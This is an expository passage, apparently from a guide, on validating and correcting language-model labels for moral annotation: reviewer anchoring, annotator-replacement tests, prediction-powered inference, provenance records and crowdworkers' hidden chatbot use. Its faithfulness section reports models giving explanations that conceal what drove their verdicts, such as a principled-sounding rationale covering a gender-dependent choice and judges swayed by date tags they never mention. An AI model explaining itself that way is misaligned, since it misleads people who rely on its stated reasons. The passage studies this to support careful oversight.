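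### Showing reasons, including opposing ones

Skywork's annotators did better work with help from AI tools, but most of their questions had checkable answers. Evidence on whether a model's explanations help people catch its mistakes is mixed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong, but they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

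*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clearer benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the model was wrong, people avoided its mistake 47.5% of the time if they saw its explanation and 27.5% if they saw only its answer. LSAT questions test reasoning, so a careful reader may be able to spot the flaw in a bad explanation. Reviewers can check a moral rationale this way only in part. They can see that it has overlooked the woman's promise, but can't check in the same way whether the promise mattered more than the stranger's need.

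A model could also give arguments for both answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, using difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Everyone gave an initial answer and then questioned the model, but half first read its arguments for each of the two possible answers.

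Reading the arguments for both sides reduced the influence of the model's preferred answer. On average, participants who read them raised the odds they gave that answer about threefold, compared with fivefold for those who didn't. The readers were also more accurate when the model was wrong. But they were not significantly more accurate overall (73% compared with 69%), and the model alone was right 75% of the time. They also scored slightly worse on a measure that takes confidence into account.

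When opposing arguments make reviewers less likely to follow a model that is usually right, their answers to factual questions become less accurate. This matters less when the aim is to record people's own moral views, so opposing arguments may suit ethical labelling better than these results suggest. However, participants in these experiments did not label moral cases, and the model would still determine which arguments reviewers see.

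The model can instead point out relevant features without giving a verdict. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this format to help people recognise AI-written text, because an explanation that opens with the answer could anchor them. For the Saturday case, the explanation might include the woman's promise and the fact that she didn't phone. Leaving out that the stranger was stranded could still steer the reviewer.

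### Choosing reviewers and designing the task

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts, or people with ties to the community under discussion, might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, but they did not test this. Experts may also label differently even without suggestions. In the German moralisation project, experts marked far more passages as moralising than student assistants did, so switching between the groups would change the labels.

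People's attitudes to AI may also affect how well they review its suggestions. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. The interface attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them and planted mistakes. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, but the test favoured them because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which would do more damage in a project whose model is right 95% of the time.

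Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections than those who only had to mark a figure as wrong. A labelling form should therefore make it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it. Some reviewers will leave a label of "wrong" in place if changing it to "not wrong" means writing a paragraph and leaving it takes one click. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference.

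Reviewers were worst at catching mistakes that they needed to understand the task to notice. They corrected 82% of figures with mistyped digits but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the gap may be due more to the difficulty of the definitions than to anchoring. The gap is still a bad sign for ethical labels, because mistakes in them are rarely as obvious as typing errors.

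### Keeping a blind sample

The most dependable way to detect anchoring is to have some people label without suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues detected the shift in their data only because they had an unaided group. A project with 10,000 cases could choose 200 at random, hide the model's labels, and collect independent verdicts alongside the reviewed ones. If annotators excused 40% of the broken promises without suggestions and 20% with them, the gap would be far too large to explain by chance.

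*From Triage to Impact* (2026), a dataset of Persian hate speech, used blind annotation to check a model's labels, including those for moral foundations. Two annotators worked without seeing each other's labels or those from Google's Gemini, and they were told not to use other AI tools. On moral foundations, the F1 score was 0.77 between the two annotators and 0.92 between the annotators and Gemini. The second score may be higher partly because of how the researchers combined the annotators' labels. But if the annotators followed the instructions, anchoring can't explain it. The same score would have been very hard to interpret if they had been reviewing Gemini's labels.

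## Testing and correcting machine labels with a human sample

A project can use independent human labels to detect anchoring, to test whether a model may replace a human annotator, and to correct totals calculated from machine labels. Totals can be misleading even when the model passes the test, and labels from a model that fails can still help to estimate a total accurately.

### Comparing a model with each annotator

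Whether a model's score is good enough depends on how well people do the same task. Matching the majority label on 80% of cases would be a poor result if a typical person matched it on 95%, but a good one if a typical person matched it on 75%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with the people it would replace. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 cases. The researcher sets aside each person's labels in turn and checks, for each case, whether the model or that person agrees better with the other people.

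Suppose three people and a model label 100 cases about broken promises. The researcher sets the first person aside and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the other two people. They agree equally well in 80 cases, the model agrees better in 8, and the person agrees better in 12. If ties count for both, the model does at least as well as the person in 88% of cases, and the person does at least as well as the model in 92%.

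Because machine labels are cheaper, the test allows the model to do slightly worse than the person it is compared with. The recommended allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The 4-point gap in the example is within the allowance for crowdworkers, but 100 cases are too few to rule out a true gap of more than 10 points, so the model doesn't count as beating this person. It would count as beating them if the proportions were the same over 400 cases.

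The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after an adjustment for running several tests at once. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some prompt on nine of the datasets.

The test works only if the same people label many of the same cases. That is unusual in crowdsourced data, where a different small group often labels each case and the published dataset may not identify the labellers.

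### Swapping one label at a time

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The team includes all three researchers behind the earlier test. The new version needs at least three human labels for each case, but it doesn't matter who gave them. One round of the test works as follows.

1. Draw a random set of cases from the dataset, allowing repeats, and draw three human labels for each case.
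2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, for these human labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each case, chosen at random, with the model's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's, and add a small margin in the model's favour.

The researchers ran 300 rounds for each real dataset. Each round uses a slightly different set of cases and labels, so the spread of the results shows how much they depend on chance. The model passes if the final figure is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

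With panels of three, the margin is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel),

so the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. The margin is small when people agree closely and larger when they don't.

One of the 20 datasets, Scruples, contains moral judgements of real-life anecdotes. The human panels had an average alpha of 0.38, so the margin was about 0.06. To pass, a model that replaced one person on the panel had to keep alpha above roughly 0.32. When the models reasoned before answering, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the panel more consistent, raising alpha to 0.45, and three other commercial models also raised it. The six small open models lowered it to between 0.08 and 0.27, so none of them passed.

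### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video, mostly on tasks that did not involve ethical judgement. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a model several chances to pass by luck. A project that picks its prompt this way should confirm the result on new cases.

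The task mattered more than the choice of model. Every text model passed at rating restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how lonely a writer seemed, even though people agreed very closely in their loneliness ratings (alpha = 0.90).

Usually nobody can check whether a model that passes the test is more accurate than the human labellers, but one set of photographs came with established labels. The researchers tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the less accurate ones did. In most of the datasets, the test gave a stable result with about 100 cases.

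Passing the test means little if people barely agree. In simulations, a model that chose labels at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. The acceptability ratings in *That is Unacceptable*, with an alpha of 0.222, would only just meet that threshold.

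The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators, such as a common prejudice.

### Passing while failing a minority

A model can pass by always giving the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of people would condemn the woman who stopped for the stranger and 40% would excuse her. Two people chosen at random agree about her 52% of the time, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always condemns her agrees with a random person 60% of the time. Replacing people with this model would raise agreement while removing the minority's view from the data. In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed, agreement was higher within the mixed panel than within the human one.

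Omar and colleagues simulated a similar situation with two groups of annotators, one larger than the other, who held different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. This was true even if the model reproduced the smaller group's views more accurately than a typical member of that group did.

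They therefore suggest a group-wise version, which runs the test separately on each group's labels. They tried it on DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 conversations with a chatbot. They divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the whole panel, but only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one also failed in two other groups.

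These failures justify investigation, but they are weak evidence that the models misrepresent Latinx raters. All were narrow, and a model given 13 tests has many chances to fail one by bad luck. Alpha was only 0.20 for the whole panel and fell to 0.14 in one group, below the researchers' recommended minimum.

A group-wise test also protects only the groups that someone has defined. People with strict views about promises might be a small minority in each of the 13 groups, so it may be better to group annotators by their answers to a separate set of questions.

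A second variant needs no group labels. It rejects a model that raises agreement too much as well as one that lowers it too much, so it would be more likely to catch the model that always condemns the woman. However, it needs far more data. In simulations with 300 cases, a model exactly as accurate as the people passed only 52% of the time. Teams that want to preserve disagreement should expect to collect more human labels than teams that want a single verdict for each case.

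### Correcting a total

Sometimes a project needs only an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would consider harmful. A biased model can help estimate this figure if people label a random sample of the answers to measure the model's bias. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 cases of broken promises and marks 30% of them "wrong". People then label a random sample of 200 of these cases without seeing the model's labels.

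| | Model says "wrong" | Model says "not wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say "wrong" | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| People say "not wrong" | 6 | 124 | 130 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

In this sample, people marked 12 more cases "wrong" than the model did, a difference of 6 percentage points. The correction adds that difference to the model's overall figure. Counting "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, the formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out in an equivalent form, is

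corrected share = model's average over all cases + average of (human label − model label) in the sample.

The result is 0.30 + (18 − 6)/200 = 0.36, or 36%. This estimates the share of all 10,000 cases in which the annotators would have said that breaking the promise was wrong, which may differ from the share in which it really was wrong. If the annotators had seen the model's labels first, anchoring could have hidden part of the difference and made the correction too small.

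The human sample gives an estimate of 35% without any help from the model. The advantage of including the model is precision, which researchers measure by the standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate. With human labels alone it is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.

The corrected estimate has two sources of chance error, the model's average over 10,000 cases and the average difference in the sample. The variance of the differences is 24/200 − 0.06² = 0.1164, so the standard error is

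√(0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000 + 0.1164 / 200) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

A project would need about 380 human labels to get the same precision without the model.

The improvement comes from adjusting for a sample that happened to be slightly unrepresentative. The model marked 29% of the sampled cases "wrong" but 30% of all cases, which suggests the sample contained slightly too few bad ones. The correction therefore raises the human estimate from 35% to 36%.

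### When the correction helps

The correction works best when the model and people usually agree, because the differences between their labels then vary little from case to case. In the example, they disagreed on 12% of cases. If they had disagreed on more than about 23%, with the same 6-point bias, the corrected estimate would have been less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

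A refinement called power tuning guards against this by giving the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. With a weight of 0, the estimate depends only on the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best weight is about three-quarters, which gives an estimate of 35.8% and lowers the standard error to 2.3 points. With large samples, a tuned estimate should be at least as precise as one based only on the human labels.

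*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that the method can do worse than human labels alone when the human sample is very small. The software it describes requires at least 15 human labels. That minimum seems low for ethical data, because if 5% of the cases concerned promises between friends, a random sample of 15 would contain none of them almost half the time.

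More machine labels can't make up for a small human sample. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that each extra machine label makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. However, the gains in precision soon become very small. Having the model label a million promise cases instead of 10,000 would barely change the standard error of the original corrected estimate, while doubling the human sample to 400 would cut it to about 1.8 points.

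Storing the model's probabilities may also help. A single label records a case as "not wrong" whether the model gave "wrong" a probability of 0.45 or 0.02. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the full set of probabilities can noticeably improve how efficiently researchers use human labels when estimating relationships between variables.

### Why a corrected total doesn't correct the labels

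The correction changes the estimated share of "wrong" cases from 30% to 36% but leaves all 10,000 labels as they were. If the sample is typical, about 900 cases labelled "not wrong" are ones people would call "wrong", and about 300 labelled "wrong" are ones they would call "not wrong". The project team knows roughly how many labels people would dispute but not which ones, so a classifier trained on the dataset would still learn from the disputed labels.

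Changing labels until the total looked right would make the labels less accurate. To reach 36%, the project could pick 600 "not wrong" labels at random and change them to "wrong". People would call only about 13% of those cases "wrong", so the change would correct about 76 labels and introduce about 524 errors.

Soft labels are a better option. In the sample, people agreed with 52 of the model's 58 "wrong" labels, and they called 18 of its 142 "not wrong" cases "wrong". The project could store a probability of 0.90 for every case the model marked "wrong" and 0.13 for every other case. These probabilities average about 36% over the dataset, so the classifier would no longer learn too low an overall rate of "wrong" judgements. They still don't distinguish the 900 cases the model missed from the thousands it labelled as people would.

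The human sample can improve the labels themselves if it reveals a pattern in the model's mistakes. For example, most of the 18 missed cases might involve someone who could have phoned and didn't. The project could then add a sentence about such cases to the instructions and have the model relabel everything. It would need a new random sample to measure the result, because instructions written to fix these 18 cases will probably work better on them than on others.

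### Choosing which cases people label

With random sampling, much of the human effort goes to texts that the model labels well. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduced confidence-driven inference, which directs more of that effort to texts that the model is likely to get wrong. The model labels every text and states how likely its answer is to be correct. People label some of the texts, and a second, simpler model learns from these how the stated confidence relates to actual mistakes. The higher a text's expected error, the more likely the procedure is to send it to a person.

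The human sample overrepresents difficult cases, so the method weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose the model is confident about 9,000 promise cases and unsure about 1,000. The project gives each confident case a 1-in-60 chance of a human label and each unsure case a 1-in-20 chance.

| | Human labels | Extra cases people mark "wrong" | Cases each label represents | Extra "wrong" cases in the full dataset |
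|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confident | 150 | 3 | 60 | 180 |
| Model unsure | 50 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 13 | | 380 |

The correction is 380 out of 10,000, or 3.8 percentage points. Without the weights it would be 13 out of 200, or 6.5 points, which is much too high because the sample contains so many unsure cases.

Every case must have some chance of entering the human sample, so people also see some of the mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Ordinary routing, by contrast, may send people only the cases where the model has low confidence.

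Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias. Labelling these requires judgement but not moral verdicts. The method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than a purely human sample to reach the same precision. With 500 human labels, its results were as precise as those from a purely human sample 30% to 319% larger.

The researchers also tried treating machine labels as though they were human labels. They calculated 90% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the answer from the full human data 90% of the time. The intervals did so for one of the five quantities estimated. For the other four, they contained the answer 69%, 52%, 2% and 0% of the time. The 0% came from the global warming task, where the machine labels reversed the direction of the relationship under study. The model also agreed with people most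 closely on this task, with a kappa of 0.57.

The savings depend on the model's confidence being informative, as it was in these tests but often wasn't in *CoAnnotating*. If confidence is misleading, the method can choose worse cases than random sampling would, which makes the estimate less precise, although the weights still prevent bias. Gligorić and colleagues also treat the human labels as correct, though they acknowledge that reasonable annotators can disagree. For ethical labels, a project would first have to decide whether the target is the majority's verdict or the share of people who hold each view.

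### Wrong conclusions from good-looking labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) show in *Large Language Model Hacking* how often uncorrected machine labels lead researchers to false conclusions. They call this "LLM hacking" when it results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from published social science, such as identifying hate speech and political positions. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions from machine labels with those from human labels.

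GPT-4o's labels produced false positives for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it 32% of the time and reversed its direction another 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the two failure rates, 26% and 36%, into an overall risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%. Newer models may do better, but some highly accurate sets of labels still led to false conclusions.

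For example, suppose people would call 30% of promise-breakers "wrong" whether they were men or women. A model agrees with people on 90% of the cases in each group, but its mistakes are always too harsh on men and too lenient on women. It marks 40% of the men and 20% of the women "wrong", creating a 20-point gap that doesn't exist in the human labels. A replacement test might miss this because it measures agreement over the whole set of cases. Baumann and colleagues found that passing the Alternative Annotator Test did not guarantee sound conclusions.

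Deliberate misuse is also easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Researchers can make this harder by publicly committing to a model and prompt before they see the results.

### Human labels alone or a corrected mixture

Baumann and colleagues compared several ways of using a limited number of human labels. The simplest mixture uses human labels where they exist and machine labels everywhere else. It had a false-positive rate of 30% to 38%, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. In a dataset of 10,000, 100 human labels replace only 1% of the machine labels, so any bias in the other 99% remains.

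But a low false-positive rate can be misleading. In the same study, random labels had a false-positive rate of only 8% because they rarely showed any significant difference, and they missed 93% of the real differences. A sample of 100 human labels is far more informative, but it is still too small to detect many real differences.

The corrected mixtures controlled false positives well. Confidence-driven inference reduced the rate to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning, a related method that corrects machine labels using a random human sample, also reduced it considerably. But the corrected methods missed or reversed real differences more often than the simple mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Much of this gap arises because the corrected methods represent uncertainty more accurately, while the simple mixture finds more differences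 partly by treating biased labels as reliable.

With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that used a model. This seems to conflict with Gligorić and colleagues' claim that a tuned estimate is never less accurate than one from human labels alone. Their guarantee applies to large samples, and they tested five quantities rather than thousands of hypotheses, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also measured different things, and a method can make estimates more precise on average but still leave many borderline results on the wrong side of the significance threshold.

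Baumann and colleagues also removed cases on which annotators disagreed, which made their human labels unusually clean. Doing the same with an ethical dataset would remove many of its most important cases. If a project can afford 1,000 human labels to test a claim about its data, using those labels alone is a sensible default, and a corrected estimate is a useful comparison. If it can afford only a few, adding labels from a strong model may reduce the overall risk of error, but the project should not present the uncorrected results as firm conclusions.

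### Checking labels of moral reasoning

Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used human checks on machine labels about ethics in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They had language models reason through moral scenarios in four steps, then had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. A step about keeping a promise despite the drawbacks might get 40 points for Kantian duty, 30 for utilitarianism, 20 for virtue ethics, and 10 and 0 for two theories that base morality on agreements between people.

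The main finding depends on these labels. Huang and colleagues report that the theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, so the models seemed to combine several ethical theories.

Three trained annotators checked the labels. Each worked on 30 items for each type of label, 20 of which were the same for all three. Their division of points had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's. Cosine similarity compares the proportions in two lists of numbers, and runs from 0 to 1 when none of the numbers are negative. In 94.4% of 90 judgements, the annotators found the changes from one theory to another logically justified.

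The similarity score is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Someone who gave every theory 20 points without reading the step would score 0.82 against the 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 in the example. The score can also hide disagreement about which theory comes first, which matters most here because the reported rate of switching depends entirely on it. If a person gave 30 points to duty and 40 to utilitarianism, the similarity would be 0.97, although the two annotators would disagree about the top theory. Huang and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate.

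The second result, that people endorsed nearly all the switches they saw, conflicts with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that most switches lacked explicit justification. GPT-OSS-120B also scored whether each switch was justified, and the average for each model's reasoning was only about 0.19 out of 1. About 18% of the reasoning from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had no switches and automatically scored 1, so that model's switches must have scored close to zero. The annotators may have accepted switches that made sense even if the text didn't explain them. If so, the human check doesn't validate the automated score, because the two measured different things.

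A more informative check would show how often people and the model chose the same leading theory. If people labelled every step in a random sample of the reasoning, the researchers could also calculate the switching rate from both sets of labels and correct the overall figure by the difference. The same kind of correction, based on the human sample, raised the estimated share of broken promises from 30% to 36%.

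## What can be known about how a label was made

A dataset may record only that a woman who broke her promise did "wrong", and not who decided this or how. A label's provenance is the record of who or what produced it, when, and under which instructions. Whether a label is transparent involves four separate questions, and human labels don't have the advantage over machine labels on all of them. The common view that human labels are transparent and machine labels opaque treats the four as one question.

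| Question | If a person labelled the case | If a model labelled the case |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what assigned the label? | Often an anonymous worker, who may have used AI | A named model, if someone noted the version |
| Under which instructions? | Guidelines, often unpublished | A prompt, which the developer can publish in full |
| For what stated reason? | Often none, because nobody asked | A written reason for every case, at little extra cost |
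| Did that reason cause the verdict? | Usually unknown | Usually unknown, but easier to test |

A published prompt is less useful if the company withdraws the model, because outsiders can read the instructions but can't rerun them.

The last question is the hardest for both people and models. In a 2012 experiment in Sweden, Lars Hall and colleagues used a trick survey form to reverse moral statements that people had just rated, and many participants then argued for the opposite of their original view. Models are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can change one detail of a case and give it to the model again in a fresh conversation, whereas a person would remember the first version.

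### How well researchers document human labels

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined how researchers reported 2,667 human labelling tasks in 1,603 papers, published between 2018 and 2025 at the main language-processing conferences and in one journal. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers stated how the researchers had recruited annotators, and for 86.0%, how many items the annotators had labelled. But the researchers released their guidelines for only 34.1% of the tasks and reported on annotators' training for only 18.7%. Reporting was no better overall in papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and bias, where annotators' backgrounds matter more.

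These figures are approximate. A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details from the papers. Its answers agreed with a checked set of human answers about as well as two people agreed with each other, but people often disagreed about whether a paper had made its guidelines available. The sample also favours papers that emphasise human labelling, so reporting elsewhere may be worse. Because of the missing details, readers of most of these papers can't check what the annotators had to do. The omissions don't show bad practice, since annotators may have had training that the paper left out.

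Delphi's training data have the same gaps. Talat and colleagues note that only some of its source datasets gave the workers' demographic details.

The field's 2022 checklist for authors seems to have made little difference to reporting, which was already improving and improved more slowly afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend similar standards for machine labels, covering the exact model and version, the prompt, the sampling settings and how researchers validated the output.

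### Whether a model's reasons are the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reveals what determined the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a testable definition. Researchers add a detail to a case and see whether the model's decision changes. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if and only if it changed the decision. For example, if a model excuses the woman who stopped for the stranger but condemns her when the story adds that she had her phone with her, its explanation should mention the phone.

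Faithfulness, measured over many cases, is the correlation between whether a detail changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. In an invented example, researchers add one detail to each of 100 cases.

| | Explanation mentions the detail | Explanation omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail changed the verdict | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Detail made no difference | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

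The correlation is

(15 × 40 − 5 × 40) / √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45) ≈ 0.20,

where 1 would be perfect. The model mentions three-quarters of the details that mattered, which sounds good. But it also mentions half of those that didn't, so only 15 of the 55 details it mentions made any difference.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. The observers were five other language models. Each predicted the answers with and without the explanation, and the score was

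(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A score of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, and 0 means that it didn't help.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried some information about how they decided. The ethical cases, taken from the Moral Machine's driving dilemmas, had the lowest average score of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, and the diabetes prediction cases had the highest, at 42.8%. If an observer could already predict 80% of a model's verdicts, a score of 6.0% would raise that to only 81.2%, while 42.8% would raise it to 88.6%.

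One of GPT-5.2's moral explanations was badly misleading. In the scenario, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it answered that the car should swerve, so the men would die in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each model answered only once, so chance may explain a single reversal. Over the whole test, though, about 7% of the explanations from leading models led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

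Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations helped nearly as much. For the Claude 4.5 models, the score was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with borrowed ones. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But the difference is small, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having any sensible account of the case. For understanding why a particular model gave a label, the difference matters more than the rest of the benefit.

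Explanations can also leave out influences that have nothing to do with the case. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models, which each chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers tagged one text as new and the other as old, then swapped the tags. On creative writing, the swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 16, and neither model ever mentioned the dates. On factual questions, two other models mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations. The models may have left things out because their reasons had to be short, and newer models may do better. Still, a labelling model that sees a tag such as "expert answer" could follow it without saying so, so a project should keep the full text of every prompt.

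A possible remedy is to have the model record its evidence first. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested models that compared summaries of documents. Misleading labels affected the models' explanations as well as their choices. Both became considerably more stable when the models first wrote notes citing passages from the source, then scored the summaries from those notes, which they couldn't edit. A model labelling the Saturday case could similarly list the promise, the stranded driver and the missing phone call before it gives a verdict. Because the notes come first, they can't have been written to fit a verdict already on the page, but this doesn't prove that they caused the verdict.

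A convincing explanation is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful to how a model made its decision. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their decisions by editing a text until they would have decided differently. Larger models succeeded more often, but one style of prompt made the edits smaller and closer to people's reasons, yet less faithful. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models nearly always used sophisticated moral language, whatever their size, and that some models' justifications didn't fit the actions they chose.

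*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of their own answers, partly because asking for an explanation can change the answer. For now, it is sensible to follow Machidon and colleagues, who treat a model's rationale as a reason that people can examine and dispute, not as evidence of what caused the output.

### When "human" labels are partly machine-made

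It can be hard to know even who assigned a label, because paid annotators can consult a chatbot without telling anyone. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites that estimate and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the Prolific platform admitted using models for open-ended questions.

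Their own survey ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

Researchers mostly relied on clues such as an AI-like writing style or unusually fast completion to identify AI-assisted answers. Neither is proof, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell genuine answers from AI-assisted ones. Of the 44 researchers, 57% had excluded suspect answers, but 14% had kept some without marking them.

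All of this evidence concerns written answers. An annotator who only clicks "wrong" or "not wrong" has less reason to consult a chatbot, because clicking is already quick. But AI use would be harder to detect, since a click has no writing style. Annotators are probably more likely to use AI for written rationales, which is a problem because those rationales are the main reason to think human labels are transparent.

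Annotators' undisclosed use of chatbots could change a verdict as well as its explanation. Suppose 60% of people would condemn the woman who broke her promise. If a random third of the annotators copy a chatbot's answer, and that answer is always "not wrong", only 40% of the recorded labels will be "wrong". The majority label will change to "not wrong" but still be recorded as human in the dataset.

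Supervision is the most direct protection against labellers using AI. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a study of moral dilemmas that banned AI tools such as ChatGPT. Participants either worked in person under direct supervision or shared their screens throughout the session. The researchers paid 31 people about US$15 an hour to choose between options in 307 dilemmas. Five people judged each four-option dilemma, with the options in random order.

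These precautions make it much more likely that the choices were the participants' own, though someone could still consult a phone out of view of the shared screen. Supervision also takes time, which limits the size of a panel. This one had 31 participants, all aged between 19 and 34. Some people may be less frank about an unpopular moral view when a researcher is watching.

The ban covered the participants' work but not the writing of the dilemmas, which GPT-5 helped with. Each dilemma had two original options and two added ones, a compromise and an alternative that reframed the problem. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Participants chose an added option 60.4% of the time when people had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The 15 models tested did so 41.0% and 82.0% of the time, respectively. The two sets contained different dilemmas,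 so authorship may not explain the models' gap, but the researchers could detect it only because they had recorded who wrote each option.

### A complete record for one label

A provenance record for the Saturday case might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Promise case 14, version 2. A person wrote it. Version 2 adds that she had her phone. | Whether editing the story changed the verdicts |
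| Guidelines | Version 3: judge what she did, not whether she owes an apology. | Which labels need redoing if the definition changes |
| Individual human labels | A: wrong (she broke a promise). B: wrong (she could have phoned). C: not wrong (the driver needed help more). | How far people agreed, and what the minority thought |
| Model and prompt | Model's name and dated version, prompt 5, sampling settings. Label: not wrong. | Whether the label can be reproduced, and which others came from the same prompt |
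| Order of viewing | A, B and C answered before seeing the model's label and reason. | Which labels are independent of the model |
| Changes | B switched to "not wrong" after seeing them. | How often the model changes people's minds, and in which direction |
| Aggregation rule | Majority of the three final human labels. The model has no vote. | What a different rule would have produced |
| Final label | Not wrong, by two to one. | Whether the published dataset matches the record |

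The record shows that two of the three people first judged the woman's conduct "wrong", and that the majority changed because one of them reconsidered after seeing the model's answer. The model therefore changed the result even though it had no vote. Without the record, the final label would look like an ordinary verdict by three people. A project that wanted independent human opinion could go back to the first labels and restore "wrong", or store a soft label of two-thirds "wrong".

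The record can't show whether B found the model's reason persuasive or simply deferred to it, or whether A's stated reason was the real one. It also depends on honest entries. If C had secretly asked a chatbot, the record would be wrong about who supplied the third label. Another field could record whether the project banned AI tools and how it enforced the ban.

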